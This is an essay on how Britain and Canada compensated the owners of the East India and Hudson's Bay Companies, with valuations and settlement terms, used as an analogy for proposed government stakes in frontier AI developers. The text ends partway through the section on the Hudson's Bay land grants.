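# Paying Off Private Owners When a State Takes Back Sovereign Powers: The Chartered Companies and AI Developers

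## What the chartered companies held and what a buy-out has to settle

A chartered company was a private company to which a state granted a monopoly on some trade and, often, the power to govern and wage war. From the early seventeenth century, European rulers relied on such companies for much of their overseas expansion. The best known are the English East India Company, which came to rule most of the Indian subcontinent, and the Hudson's Bay Company, which held a vast tract of what is now Canada. When governments took these powers back in the nineteenth century, the stockholders of both companies received payment.

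People in American politics have begun to argue over whether the government should own part or all of the frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anyone designing or judging such a takeover could learn a good deal from the older buy-outs, but only after working out what the chartered companies had to sell.

### What a charter granted

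A charter was a formal grant from a monarch or a legislature. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, call the companies with the fullest charters "company-states". They were owned by private investors and run for profit, but they could found colonies, try civil and criminal cases, mint coin, collect taxes, conduct diplomacy and make war on non-European peoples. Rulers had little money and could not project much force across an ocean, so they handed the work to merchants. The merchants wanted something in return for risking their capital, and a monopoly was the cheapest thing a ruler could give.

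The charter that Charles II gave the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670 is a good example of what a chartered company held. It granted the company a permanent monopoly on trade in the lands and waters beyond the entrance to Hudson Strait. It also made the company's members "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of the territory, named Rupert's Land, for a rent of two elks and two black beavers, due whenever the monarch visited. The people who already lived there were not party to the grant. The company could make laws and fine people for breaking them, and its local governors and councils could judge everyone who lived under them, by English law. It could build forts, send out warships, make peace or war with any non-Christian people, and arrest English subjects who came without its permission. The king kept allegiance and ultimate sovereignty.

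Other grants were shorter. Elizabeth I gave the East India Company its monopoly in 1600 for fifteen years, and she could end it on two years' notice if the trade proved unprofitable to the realm, according to the history chapter *The Constitution of the First English East India Company*. The Dutch republic gave its own East India company a twenty-one-year grant in 1602. A state that can end a grant by giving notice and waiting has much less reason to pay for it than one that has promised it for ever.

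The owners of a company held its stock. At first the members of the East India Company subscribed cash for particular voyages. They had promised £30,133 by September 1599, and they had to raise £68,373 before the first fleet sailed. Later the money went into a continuing joint stock, which the company kept to trade with, and holders could buy and sell their portions among themselves. Dealers quoted prices per £100 of stock, so at a price of 150 a buyer paid £150 for stock with a face value of £100. Stockholders elected the governor and the committee that ran the business (in the Hudson's Bay Company, each £100 of stock carried one vote), and they received their share of the profits as dividends. A holder, whom nineteenth-century writers called a proprietor, owned a claim on whatever the company earned, whether from trade or from taxes.

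Phillips and Sharman argue that the chartered companies could run ports and sea routes at a profit but struggled once they had large populations to administer, and that sharper rivalry between the European powers then raised their military costs. Some of the companies went broke. Meanwhile, European governments had grown strong enough to fight and rule at a distance themselves, and no longer needed companies to do it for them.

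How the companies ruled also mattered. Edmund Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, told the House of Commons that the East India Company commanded 60,000 soldiers, drew £7 million a year from its territories and controlled the lives of thirty million people. He wanted Parliament to take the administration away from the company because he thought it had governed those people abominably.

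### Authority, property and organisation

A state that takes over a chartered company may acquire three different things. The first is the delegated authority to govern, hold courts, raise troops and shut out competitors. The state granted this authority and may be free to withdraw it without buying it back. The second is property, such as land, ships, forts, goods and cash. The third is a working organisation, meaning the people, contacts and accumulated knowledge that make the authority and property useful. Nobody holds legal title to the organisation, and many of its people can resign.

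A share of stock was a claim on all of these together, at a single price. An English quarrel of 1692 shows how much trouble that can cause. Early that year the House of Commons asked William III to dissolve the East India Company and set up another. A London pamphlet of 1693, *An Account of Some Transactions in the Honourable House of Commons*, reprints the papers that the government and the company then exchanged. (Its compiler was no friend of the company and suggests in the margin that its "Humble Answer" was really an insolent one, but he gives both sides at length.)

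The king's Privy Council proposed to fold the company into a larger one with a fund of between £1.5 million and £2 million. It would count the old stock towards that fund at £744,000, provided the old members gave security that their assets would produce that much after debts. If they would give security only for a smaller sum, the Council would count that sum instead. If the assets produced more than £744,000, the old members could keep the difference. Impartial valuers would price the forts.

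The directors replied that a thing is worth what it will sell for, and that their stock was selling at 150. The Council also wanted large holders to sell their excess stock at "100 l. for 100 l.", which suggests that £744,000 was the face value. If so, the company's market value was about £1,116,000. The directors claimed as good a right to the forts and towns in India as to their warehouses in England. They said the forts and towns had cost more than £1 million before interest, and they did not intend to leave until they were paid.

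Both sides had reasonable grounds for their price. The Council was pricing the property that would be left once the company had sold its goods, paid its debts and handed over its forts. A buyer of stock on the Exchange was pricing that property plus the future profits of a monopoly run by people who knew how to run it. The gap of some £372,000 is a rough measure of what the market thought the authority and the organisation were worth, since the valuers might have found that the forts were worth more than the Council assumed. The stockholders had a fair case for 150 unless the Crown could take the monopoly back for nothing, in which case it had no reason to pay for that part.

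The Crown could take the authority back, but only slowly. William's lawyers told him that he could dissolve the company only on three years' notice, and that no new company could trade until the three years were up. He decided against giving notice because he feared that the company would neglect the trade in its final years and that, with nobody else ready or allowed to take over, the nation might lose the trade altogether.

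The following year he had an even better opportunity, because the company missed the first payment of a new tax on its stock, which put the validity of its charters in doubt. William and Mary could have let the whole grant lapse without paying anything. Instead, they issued a new charter that October, saying that a forfeiture would cause disorder for the company and for the people it employed in remote parts of the world.

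A company can also give up its governing powers and continue to exist. In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company surrendered its rights of government to Queen Victoria by deed, and carried on as a company. When it obtained a supplemental charter in 1884, its complaints about the old one were administrative, concerning annual elections, compulsory oaths and the lack of proxy votes.

In 1692 the East India directors were already disputing how freely a state could withdraw what it had granted. They pointed out that a great many English manors had also begun as royal grants, and they plainly expected the landowners on the Privy Council to see that the same reasoning threatened their own estates. The argument is a good one for property such as a warehouse, but much weaker for the power to try and punish the people who live nearby, and Burke attacked it on that point ninety years later. He conceded that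 the company's rights had been "bought for money", several times over, but said that Parliament had sold its authority and not its control. He held that power over other people is always a trust for their benefit, and that a trustee who abuses it forfeits it.

Burke thought abuse justified taking away a company's political power only if the object affected was important and the abuse was great, habitual and beyond the company's power to cure. Those conditions are demanding, but by his reasoning a government that could prove them would owe nothing for the political power itself, whatever the company had once paid for it.

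### Where AI developers fit

The main asset of a frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is its models. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and that anyone with access can copy as a file. The developer also uses data centres, which it may own or rent, and employs staff who know how to train the next model.

The main difference between the two cases is that the chartered companies got their public powers from a charter, while AI developers built their capability without any such grant. No government gave OpenAI a monopoly, so no government can end one by giving three years' notice. A state could hope to take back chartered powers for nothing, but AI developers have none to take back. They do have property and organisation, for which a state had to pay the chartered companies, or at least keep them happy. A government can still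 restrict what developers do. How far it may go before it owes them money depends on the law of takings, under which the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

Burke's principle that power over other people is a trust applies however the holder acquired that power, so someone who wanted a cheap takeover might cite it here. But the remedy he drew from it was that Parliament could take back its rights once the company had broken the contract, and that depended on Parliament having granted those rights.

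In both the chartered companies and AI developers, private holders own something the state regards as strategic. The companies held a sovereign capability, meaning a power normally reserved to a state, such as governing territory or waging war. It is debatable whether a frontier model is also a sovereign capability, as a strategic weapon is, but the ownership of AI companies has already become a political question. In June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take direct equity stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund; Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further.

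The objections came quickly. Adam Thierer argued against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), mostly mocked Republicans for buying into private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), called instead for outright seizure and suggested giving the owners "$20 and bus fare".

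### The decisions a settlement has to make

Most of these people are arguing about whether the government should own AI companies at all. A government that had decided to own them would still face six decisions, in a rough order because each one limits the options for the next.

1. What does the state take? It might want the authority, the property, the organisation, or only a block of shares. For an AI developer the choice runs from a copy of the weights to the whole company with its staff.

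2. Is payment due? Ackerman's answer is that it is not, or hardly. Burke's would depend on proof of abuse. The answer can also differ for different parts of what the state takes, as it did in 1692, when the Privy Council was ready to credit the old members with their goods and forts but offered nothing for the monopoly.

3. Who is paid? Stock changes hands. The East India directors claimed in 1692 that the equivalent of their whole stock found new owners about every two years, and that many holders had paid more than the current price. A settlement at face value would have fallen hardest on the latest buyers, while those who had sold at the top kept their gains. Other people may have claims that come before the stockholders'. The Privy Council wanted the company's debts cleared first, along with anything it owed to the Mughal emperor and his subjects.

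4. What is the price? The candidates include what the assets cost, what they would fetch if sold separately, what the shares trade at, and going-concern value, which is what a working business is worth beyond the sum of its separate assets. These can lie very far apart. The East India directors argued from cost when they discussed their forts and from the market when they discussed their stock.

5. In what form does the state pay? Cash is only one possibility. Parliament guaranteed the East India Company's stockholders a dividend in 1833, and the Hudson's Bay Company gave up Rupert's Land for a mixture of money and land. The form decides who carries the risk afterwards, so two offers with the same headline figure can be worth quite different amounts.

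6. How do the parties reach terms? They can negotiate, or go to a court or an arbitrator, or the legislature can simply impose a figure. William III tried consent first. The company promised in writing to accept whatever regulations he thought proper, read them, and rejected nearly every one that mattered, whereupon he passed the whole business to Parliament. What each side can expect if the talks fail, its outside option, does much to determine how far it will give way.

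## How Britain paid off the East India Company's shareholders, 1833–1874

By 1833 the East India Company governed about a hundred million people in India and held a monopoly on Britain's trade with China. Its proprietors owned £6 million of stock, which paid a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year. Britain took forty years to buy them out, using money from India throughout. In 1833 Parliament ended the company's trade, claimed its assets for the government of India and promised the proprietors the same dividend until at least 1874. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857, and the dividend continued. In 1874 Parliament paid the proprietors £200 for each £100 of stock and dissolved the company.

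### The bargain of 1833

The company's China monopoly, in practice a tea monopoly, and its right to govern India were both due to lapse in April 1834. According to The Spectator, the Duke of Wellington warned the company's chairman in October 1830 that his government meant to open the China trade to other merchants. Wellington soon lost office, but the next government intended the same. In December 1832 Charles Grant, the minister responsible for India, sent the company a "paper of hints" with his terms. In February 1833 he gave it until 23 March to agree. If it refused, he would ask Parliament to govern India without it.

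Grant had no great complaint about how the company ruled. He wanted it to stop ruling and trading at the same time, as he told the Commons in a very long speech that Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports under 13 June 1833. Indians could not help suspecting that a government of merchants governed for profit, he said, and a company that paid its dividends out of tea had no particular reason to watch what it spent in India. (Hardly anyone was there to hear him. Thomas Macaulay complained a few weeks later that an ordinary turnpike bill drew more members.)

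Parliament turned the bargain into law that August. These were the terms that mattered to a stockholder:

- The China monopoly ended on 22 April 1834. Under the *Government of India Act, 1833*, the company then had to close its business and sell its merchandise, warehouses and other commercial assets.
- The company held everything it owned in trust for the Crown, for the service of the government of India. The first section of the *Government Of India Act, 1833* extinguished every claim the company had on that property for its own benefit, except the dividend.
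- The dividend stayed at £10 10s. for each £100 of stock, or £630,000 a year in all. It came out of the revenues of India.
- From April 1874 Parliament could redeem the dividend, meaning end it by paying a capital sum. The price was £200 for each £100 of stock. Grant had proposed three years' notice, but the Act required only twelve months.
- The company went on governing India until 30 April 1854. If Parliament removed it from the government at that date or later, it could demand the £200 straight away.
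- A security fund of £2 million, taken from the company's own assets, would accumulate at interest towards the eventual redemption.

Grant offered to redeem the annuity at £100 for every £5 5s. a year, a yield of 5.25 per cent. At that rate, the £10.50 paid each year on £100 of stock was worth £200, so redeeming all the stock would cost £12 million.

In effect, Parliament bought the company's property in 1833 and leased it the authority to govern for twenty years. According to The Spectator's account of the proprietors' April meetings, one of them, Sir Harford Jones Brydges, compared the company to a tenant whose lease from the government was running out. He meant that a good tenant deserved a renewal. But a landlord does not normally pay a tenant for leaving at the end of a lease, and Parliament never made a separate payment for the power to govern.

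### The quarrel over security

The proprietors argued about the offer for days. One called the terms "Algerine", implying that the ministers were pirates. Charles Buller, a member of Parliament, advised accepting the offer at once. Captain Gowan, who had been in India and thought parts of it badly governed, considered £630,000 a year very generous. He doubted that the company owned enough to justify refusing it.

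The shareholders worried that the dividend might not be paid, though few objected to its size, which was what they had received for the past forty years. When Sir Robert Peel asked Grant in the Commons whether Britain would be answerable for the payment, Grant said it would not. The dividend would depend entirely on the Indian revenue, which was about £22 million in 1828–29, against a debt of £40 million. The directors pointed out that this revenue did not cover India's spending. They said that profits from China had for years paid the dividend and covered the Indian deficit, and that without them the company's debt would have been £17 million higher.

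Grant answered with the security fund. He first proposed to set aside £1.2 million and let it grow to £6 million. The proprietors thought that much too little. Ministers raised the sum to £2 million, with a ceiling of £12 million. They also agreed that the company could borrow against the fund to keep up the dividend if money from India ran short. The dividend was £630,000 a year, so £2 million would cover a little over three years.

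The directors then asked for £3 million. They argued that the fund should equal the whole redemption price after forty years, and that £2 million would not grow to that amount. Grant refused, and most of the directors gave way, though the chairman and his deputy recorded their dissent.

The directors were right. The fund had to earn about 4.6 per cent a year to grow from £2 million to £12 million in forty years. By the spring of 1873 it had reached only about £7.5 million, according to the minister who had to find the rest, having grown at roughly 3.4 per cent a year. At that rate, £3 million would have grown to a little over £11 million, nearly the full £12 million, and Grant's original £1.2 million to about £4.5 million.

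### What the promise was worth

A proprietor in 1834 could expect £10.50 a year for forty years and then £200, provided that Parliament redeemed the stock as soon as it could. Parliament would want to do that if it could borrow at less than 5.25 per cent. The value of the promise for each £100 of stock, at an interest rate *r*, was

10.5 × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−40) / *r* + 200 × (1 + *r*)^−40.

The first part is the value of the dividends and the second is the value of the final payment. (The formula treats the dividend as arriving once a year, when in fact half came every six months, so it slightly understates the value.)

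| Interest rate | Value per £100 of stock | Value of all the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | £249 | £15.0 million |
| 5% | £209 | £12.5 million |
| 5.25% | £200 | £12.0 million |
| 6% | £177 | £10.6 million |

Most of the value lay in the dividends, because at a discount rate of 4 per cent the £200 due in 1874 was worth only about £42 in 1834. The choice of rate depends on how far one trusts the Indian revenue. The same formula would price a guaranteed dividend for an AI developer's shareholders, and there would be a similar dispute over the rate.

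In return, the proprietors gave up the company's commercial assets, which the company valued at £19 million. One proprietor told the April meetings that the company would have £20 million left after paying all demands, and another, Randle Jackson, spoke of a capital of £21 million. If those figures were sound, the government got a bargain. To break even on £19 million of assets, the proprietors would have had to value the promise at an interest rate of about 2.8 per cent. A Mr Goldsmid complained that the government was robbing the company of £5 million, roughly the difference between £20 million of assets and a promise worth £15 million.

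Jackson wanted the proprietors instead to put their own property into British government funds and live on the interest. With £19 million, a yield of 3.3 per cent would have produced the whole £630,000, and the later growth of the security fund suggests that such a yield was achievable. This would have been better for the proprietors, who would have had the same income without depending on India. Jackson also argued that they could go on trading, since an Act of William III's reign had given them a permanent right to do so, with or without a monopoly.

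But the £19 million was the company's own figure. Grant told the Commons that the company's accounts were so complicated that examining them would lead only to a long and unsatisfactory argument, and he called the settlement a compromise for that reason. He also had reason to think the trade was failing. He put the profits from China at £1.3 million in the first five years of the previous fifteen, £830,000 in the next five and £565,000 in the last five. These are presumably yearly averages, because otherwise the trade could not have paid the dividend, as the directors said it did. If so, by 1833 the trade no longer quite covered the £630,000 dividend, even with the monopoly. Between 1813–14 and 1829–30, the private merchants at Canton increased their trade from £9 million to £31 million, while the company's shrank from £13.5 million to £11.6 million.

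The proprietors were exchanging a shrinking income and disputed assets for a fixed income with a fixed price at the end, and they accepted by a very large majority in a ballot. It is hard to say whether they did well. If the assets were really worth £19 million after debts, they sold cheaply. If an auditor would have cut that figure to £10 million, India paid them several million pounds for a monopoly that was about to expire anyway.

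### Why the proprietors had little to lose in 1858

Once Parliament had fixed the dividend, stockholders received £10.50 whether the company gained or lost territory, so it no longer mattered much to them who governed India. In 1853 Parliament left the company in charge without setting a new end date. After the rebellion, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown in August 1858.

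The shareholders lost nothing when the Crown took over the government of India in 1858. Their dividend continued, and they could demand early redemption at £200 for each £100 of stock. A shareholder who waited could expect sixteen more years of dividends and then the £200, together worth about £229 in 1858 at an interest rate of 4 per cent, or £205 at 5 per cent. Early redemption made sense only for someone who could earn more than 5.25 per cent elsewhere at similar risk. The company did not use the right, and India was still paying the full annual dividend of £630,000 in 1873.

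The shareholders' right to demand redemption was still valuable because it gave the government a reason to keep the dividend safe. Assuming steady growth, the security fund held about £4.5 million in 1858. If shareholders had demanded redemption then, India would have had to find another £7.5 million just after a ruinous war.

The company still resisted. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had worked there since he was seventeen, drafted a petition to Parliament for the company early in 1858. He defended its record and argued that India would be worse off under a minister who changed with the party in power. Grant had made much the same point in 1833, when he praised the company for shielding India from the quarrels of British politics. If the guarantee had bought the company's consent, the petition needs explaining.

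The most likely answer is that the guarantee protected the stockholders, while the directors and their officials had other things to lose. The directors controlled appointments in India. In 1833 Colonel Leicester Stanhope had suggested selling those appointments each year and estimated they would fetch £600,000, nearly as much as the whole dividend. The patronage was worth less by 1858, because Parliament had opened the civil posts to competitive examination in 1853, but the directors still had some of it, along with their position. The 1833 settlement did not compensate them for losing either. Mill also plainly believed what he wrote about how to govern India, so a guaranteed dividend would not have changed his view.

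The argument in 1858 was therefore about government, whereas the proprietors in 1833 had spent days arguing about money. This fits the view that the guarantee had made the company's owners much easier to deal with, but doesn't prove it. The rebellion had discredited the company so badly that Parliament could probably have forced the change through even if the stockholders had been angry.

### Redemption, 1873–74

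Parliament gave notice to redeem the dividend as soon as the contract allowed. Hansard records that on 26 March 1873 the Commons ordered the Speaker to notify the company in writing that Parliament would redeem it on 30 April 1874. It also records that the House approved a loan of up to £8 million for the government of India that day, secured on Indian revenues.

M. E. Grant Duff, the junior minister for India, explained the sums in a debate dated 28 April in Hansard. Redemption would cost £12 million, of which the security fund would supply about £7.5 million. India would borrow the other £4.5 million at 4 per cent, paying £180,000 a year in interest. He told the House that India would gain £450,000 a year "at one sweep", since it would stop paying £630,000 a year. Henry Fawcett, who led the opposition to the loan, objected that the bill did nothing to stop ministers from spending the money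 on something else, but the House voted against him by 88 to 46.

Redemption cut India's yearly payments by £450,000, but that figure overstates the gain, because India also used up a fund of £7.5 million that had been growing by around £255,000 a year. Allowing for that, the gain was nearer £200,000. Redemption was still a good deal for India. Each £100 of stock paid £10.50 a year in perpetuity, which was worth £262.50 at an interest rate of 4 per cent, and the contract let Parliament redeem it for £200. Across the whole £6 million of stock the difference came to £3.75 million, which the proprietors had given up in 1833 by agreeing to a fixed price.

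The company's last stockholders objected to handing the security fund to the Secretary of State for India so long before they were paid. Their objection was reasonable, because the fund was their only security apart from the Indian revenue. According to Hansard, Grant Duff told the Commons on 21 April that an amendment had already met the main part of this complaint. The company then asked for its lawyers to address the House of Lords against the bill. The Duke of Argyll, the Secretary of State for India, thought it had no standing to do so, and Hansard reports that he called what was left of the company "the shadow of a shade". He said that everyone had known the date and the price for forty years, and that he could not see why anyone was surprised.

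The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* ended the dividend on 30 April 1874. It also let the Secretary of State offer to exchange the old stock for other securities (a commutation) on whatever terms he thought fit. The Edinburgh Gazette printed his offer on 9 January 1874. Stockholders could choose between two kinds of government stock, and those who did nothing would receive cash.

| Received for £100 of company stock | Yearly income | Amount on offer |
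|---|---|---|
| £200 of India 4% stock | £8.00 | £2 million, enough to replace £1 million of company stock |
| £220 of Reduced 3% annuities, a British government stock | £6.60 | £3 million, enough to replace £1.36 million of company stock |
| £200 in cash | Whatever the holder could earn on it | No limit |

The two exchanges together could cover only about two-fifths of the company's stock, so at least £7.3 million had to be paid in cash. The Secretary of State could create new Indian stock but not new British government stock, so the Reduced annuities probably came from the security fund. Offering them to the proprietors would have saved him from having to sell them.

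Proprietors took up all the India 4% stock almost at once. The offer, dated 3 January, gave them until the end of the month to apply, first come, first served. A file in the British Library's East India Company records contains 200 applications for the stock, dated from 9 to 14 January, that arrived too late. Officials accepted none after the 13th. A proprietor in Scotland who first saw the offer in that Friday's *Gazette* had at most four days to apply.

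The rush for the 4 per cent Indian stock suggests that investors valued it at more than its face value, since otherwise they could have taken £200 in cash and bought the same thing in the market. It also suggests that they had more confidence in Indian credit than the proprietors of 1833, who had doubted that India could pay them at all. The advantage of the Reduced annuities was less clear. They were worth more than cash only if they were selling for more than about £91 per £100, and they suited someone who would accept a lower income in return for a British government promise.

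A proprietor who had lived on £10.50 a year now had £8.00 or £6.60, a cut of 24 or 37 per cent. This was hard on anyone who had treated the dividend as permanent, but it did not breach the bargain, because part of the dividend had always been a return of capital. Someone who paid £249 for the stock in 1834, its value at 4 per cent, would get £200 back in 1874. To make up the £49 difference, he needed to save and invest about ten shillings (£0.50) of his £10.50 each year.

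The company ceased to exist on 1 June 1874. Redemption money left uncollected for ten years went to the revenues of India, although the owners could still claim it.

### The burden on India

Over the forty years, the proprietors received £25.2 million in dividends, followed by £12 million in cash and stock. Indian taxpayers, who had no vote on the deal, paid nearly all of it.

Some of the proprietors raised this objection themselves in April 1833. Sir Charles Forbes told them that the people of England would refuse to pay taxes to support the government of India, and asked why the people of India should pay taxes to support the dividends of Englishmen. Jackson warned that Indians now had newspapers in their own languages and would notice. Both men had an interest in the argument, since they also wanted the company to keep its assets, but their point was fair. Ministers said something similar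 forty years later, when it suited them. Grant Duff said that Parliament had "saddled" India with the payment, and Argyll called the company a heavy burden on the Indian government. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian economist who later sat in the House of Commons, argued against British rule on the grounds that it drained wealth from India to Britain each year, and by his reasoning the dividend was part of that drain.

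Grant defended the arrangement in 1833 by arguing that India was buying the company's commercial assets, which the company handed over for the use of the Indian government. If these were really worth £19 million, India received more than the £12.5 million to £15 million that its promise was worth. Grant thought any loss to India would be trifling. He added that India would gain from having a government that no longer traded, and that holders of Indian debt would now have a secure legal title, which had previously been open to question.

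This is a reasonable answer to the objection that India got nothing for its money, but it depends on a figure that Grant had declined to check. The company had also mixed its commercial and government accounts, so Indian taxes may have funded some of the assets it surrendered, in which case India was paying for its own property.

Grant was also too hopeful about the revenue. He predicted a surplus of nearly £200,000 for 1834 and larger ones after that. In April 1852 his successor told the Commons that Indian revenue had risen to £24.4 million but spending had risen to about £25 million, with a deficiency of £6.78 million. That was probably the accumulated shortfall since 1833. If so, the roughly £11 million in dividends that India had paid the proprietors over the same years was enough to account for it, though wars in Afghanistan, Sind and the Punjab had cost far more.

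The defence is weakest on Britain's share. Parliament ended the China monopoly mainly because British merchants and manufacturers, who gained the trade, wanted it ended. The British Treasury kept collecting between £3 million and £4 million a year in duty on tea. A settlement that charged those who benefited would have made Britain pay at least part of the £630,000, but Grant had assured Peel that Britain would pay none of it.

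## How Canada bought out the Hudson's Bay Company, 1863–1870

In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to hand Rupert's Land back to the Crown so that Canada could take it over. Canada paid £300,000 in cash and let the company keep land around its trading posts and claim a twentieth of the best farmland on the prairies as surveyors laid it out. Unlike the East India Company's proprietors, who had exchanged an uncertain business for a fixed income, the Hudson's Bay shareholders got a modest sum at once and a stake in a region with almost no farmers. Most of their money came after 1900.

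First Nations and the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, lived on this land and had no part in the sale. The Métis of the Red River settlement, at what is now Winnipeg, held up the transfer for nearly seven months.

### The investors of 1863

The shareholders who sold to Canada had not owned the company for long. In the early 1860s Edward Watkin, a railway promoter, wanted to build a railway and a telegraph line across the company's territory to the Pacific. When promoters asked for a right of way and some of the fertile land, the company's governor, Henry Berens, replied, "If these gentlemen are so patriotic, why don't they buy us out?" Watkin then bought out the existing shareholders.

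*Financializing a Junk Charter* (Tough, 2018) reconstructs the 1863 sale of the Hudson's Bay Company. The International Financial Society, an investment bank only a few weeks old, bought the company's £500,000 of stock. It paid £300 for each £100 share, or £1.5 million in all, when the market price was about £190. The Society then resold the company to the public with a nominal capital of £2 million, divided into 100,000 shares of £20.

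The historian E. E. Rich thought the Society had made an easy half a million pounds. P. L. Cottrell, who worked from its business records, disagreed. He found that the Society had put £200,000 into the company for a telegraph and roads, and had paid well over £150,000 in expenses and shares of the profit for Watkin and other participants. The Society kept about £120,000, which Cottrell thought a normal commission for the time.

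The new shareholders were buying land. Tough (1992) puts the company's annual profits at only £35,000, less than 2 per cent of the new capital of £2 million. Its tangible assets came to £1,081,000, so the new capital made sense only if the land was worth about another £1 million. According to the prospectus, the company would open the south of the territory to European colonists and sell mining grants.

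In 1866 the directors of the Hudson's Bay Company asked the shareholders whether it should start colonising the south, and advised against it. The shareholders rejected the idea by 53,942 shares to 5,308. The governor, Sir Edmund Head, explained that settlers would need a government. The company was unwilling to provide one without the prospect of immediate profit, and the British government would set up a colony only on terms that took away most of the company's land. The company still had the power to govern, but that power had become an expense, and the owners were waiting for somebody to buy that power from them.

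### A charter that nobody would take to court

Canada was the obvious buyer, but its ministers did not think they should have to pay. They argued that Charles II's charter was invalid. Even if it was good, they said, it did not cover the fertile belt, the prairie and parkland between Lake Winnipeg and the Rocky Mountains that explorers thought fit for farming. (The charter excepted land that subjects of other Christian rulers already held, and the Canadians said that the French had got there first.)

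Nobody had ever tested the company's title to the land in court. The British government could hardly sue over a charter the Crown had granted, and the Canadians, though confident of their case, preferred not to risk a lawsuit. But the company could not sell farms to settlers while its title was in doubt.

In December 1867 Canada's Parliament tried to get round the problem by asking the Queen to annex the territory first and let Canadian courts decide afterwards what the company was owed. This would have suited Canada well, since it would already have held the land while the company argued for its money.

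Canada was also in a hurry. William McDougall, the minister of public works, warned his colleagues that month that American miners and farmers were moving west quickly and that the United States openly wanted more territory. The Americans had just bought Alaska from Russia. McDougall wanted Britain to make the transfer without negotiating with "private or third parties", plainly meaning the company.

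The British government refused. It said it could not transfer the powers of government consistently with the charter without an Act of Parliament, and Parliament passed the Rupert's Land Act in July 1868. The Act let the company surrender its rights to the Queen on terms they both agreed to, but she could accept only after Canada's Parliament had approved the terms for admitting the territory. Parliament avoided ruling on the charter by referring to rights "granted or purported to be granted". Canada could still say that the charter was worthless, but the company now had a veto over any transfer of the land under the Act.

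### From a shilling an acre to Granville's terms

The company's new shareholders had hoped for about £5 million, but the directors asked for less. By May 1868 they wanted a shilling for every acre the government sold and a quarter of its revenue from gold and silver, until the company had received £1 million. At one stage they also wanted 6,000 acres around each post and a tenth of all the land the government disposed of.

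McDougall and George-Étienne Cartier, another Canadian minister, went to London in October to negotiate. In December the Colonial Office, the British department responsible for the colonies, suggested giving the company some land, plus a quarter of the land receipts and of some gold and silver revenue, again up to £1 million. The shareholders disliked the lack of a large upfront payment, and the Canadians didn't want to take revenue away from whatever government had to run the territory.

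Cartier and McDougall set out their valuation in a letter of 8 February 1869, which Tough summarises. They took the £1.5 million that the Society had paid in 1863 and subtracted £1,393,569, their figure for the company's other assets, which left £106,431 as the price of the land. They offered a final payment of £100,000, mainly to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

The method was sensible, but the land value it gives depends heavily on the asset figure. On Tough's figure of £1,081,000, the Society paid £419,000 for the land. The Canadians also used the lower of two sale prices. The public paid £2 million for the company shortly after the Society bought it. Subtracting the £200,000 of new money and the Canadians' own asset figure still leaves roughly £400,000 for the land.

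They had a better argument about delay. Going by Upper Canada's experience, they reckoned that the company would need 280 years to collect its £1 million, at £3,575 a year, and asked what such an annuity was worth at the time. At 5 per cent interest it was worth about £71,500, because payments more than a century away add almost nothing to the present value. Anyone offering a share of future revenue up to a fixed ceiling should first calculate its present value in this way.

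Lord Granville, the new colonial secretary, ended the argument on 9 March 1869 by proposing terms that each side had to accept or reject as a whole. If either refused, he would recommend that the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the highest court for colonial cases, examine the rights of the Crown and the company. The company would then risk everything on a two-century-old charter, and Canada would face a long delay while Americans moved west. Granville had sounded out the Canadians on the terms before sending them to the company, and had persuaded them not to go home.

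Sir Stafford Northcote, now the company's governor, tried to raise its share of the fertile belt from a twentieth to a tenth, but the Canadians refused. He also failed to get Canada to pay the bishop of Rupert's Land. The two sides settled the remaining details in two memoranda that March, and *The Times* advised the shareholders to accept because they would probably never see such good terms again. They accepted on 9 April, though many objected to getting only £300,000 and some vague prospects for their £2 million. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons four days later that Canada had six months to agree, and the Canadian Parliament did so in less than two.

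These were the main terms, from the Deed of Surrender that the company sealed in November 1869, which Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory* reproduces:

- Canada would pay £300,000 when it received Rupert's Land.
- The company kept its posts and could choose a block of land beside each one, about 50,000 acres in total.
- For fifty years it could claim up to one-twentieth of any land set out for settlement in the fertile belt. The parties would draw lots for the particular blocks, and the company would pay its share of the survey, up to 8 cents an acre.
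- The company could carry on trading, and Canada would put no special tax on its land, trade or employees.
- Canada became responsible for any claims by "Indians" to compensation for land needed for settlement.

In return the company gave up its rights of government and all its other land in the territory. The UK Privy Council's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory Order*, which completed the transfer in June 1870, also records a side agreement that gave Canada six months to pay after the Queen accepted the surrender, with interest at 5 per cent. Britain contributed no money but offered to guarantee the loan Canada would use to pay.

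### What the cash came to

With 100,000 shares, £300,000 was £3 for each £20 share. How poor that looked depended on what a shareholder compared it with.

| Compared with | Amount | £300,000 as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| The company's nominal capital | £2 million | 15% |
| The price the Society paid in 1863 | £1.5 million | 20% |
| The company's market value, as the Canadians gave it in early 1869 | £1.35 million | 22% |
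| What the new shareholders had hoped for | £5 million | 6% |

But the shareholders kept the company. The Canadians valued its other assets at about £13.94 a share, so with the £3 in cash a shareholder had £16.94 for every £20 paid in 1863. To recover his money without interest, he needed the land claim to be worth another £3.06 a share, or £306,000 in all. In 1869 he had good reason to doubt that it was, because the whole company's market value was £43,569 less than the Canadians' figure for the other assets alone. Investors either put no value on the land or did not believe the asset figure.

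### What the land earned

The company's surveyors and lawyers spent decades working out which plots of land made up its one-twentieth share. In 1872 the Canadian Parliament adopted a system of square townships, each with 36 sections of one square mile. A twentieth of 36 is 1.8, so the company took 1¾ sections in most townships and two in every fifth. It gave up drawing lots and accepted sections 8 and 26 everywhere, regardless of the quality of the land.

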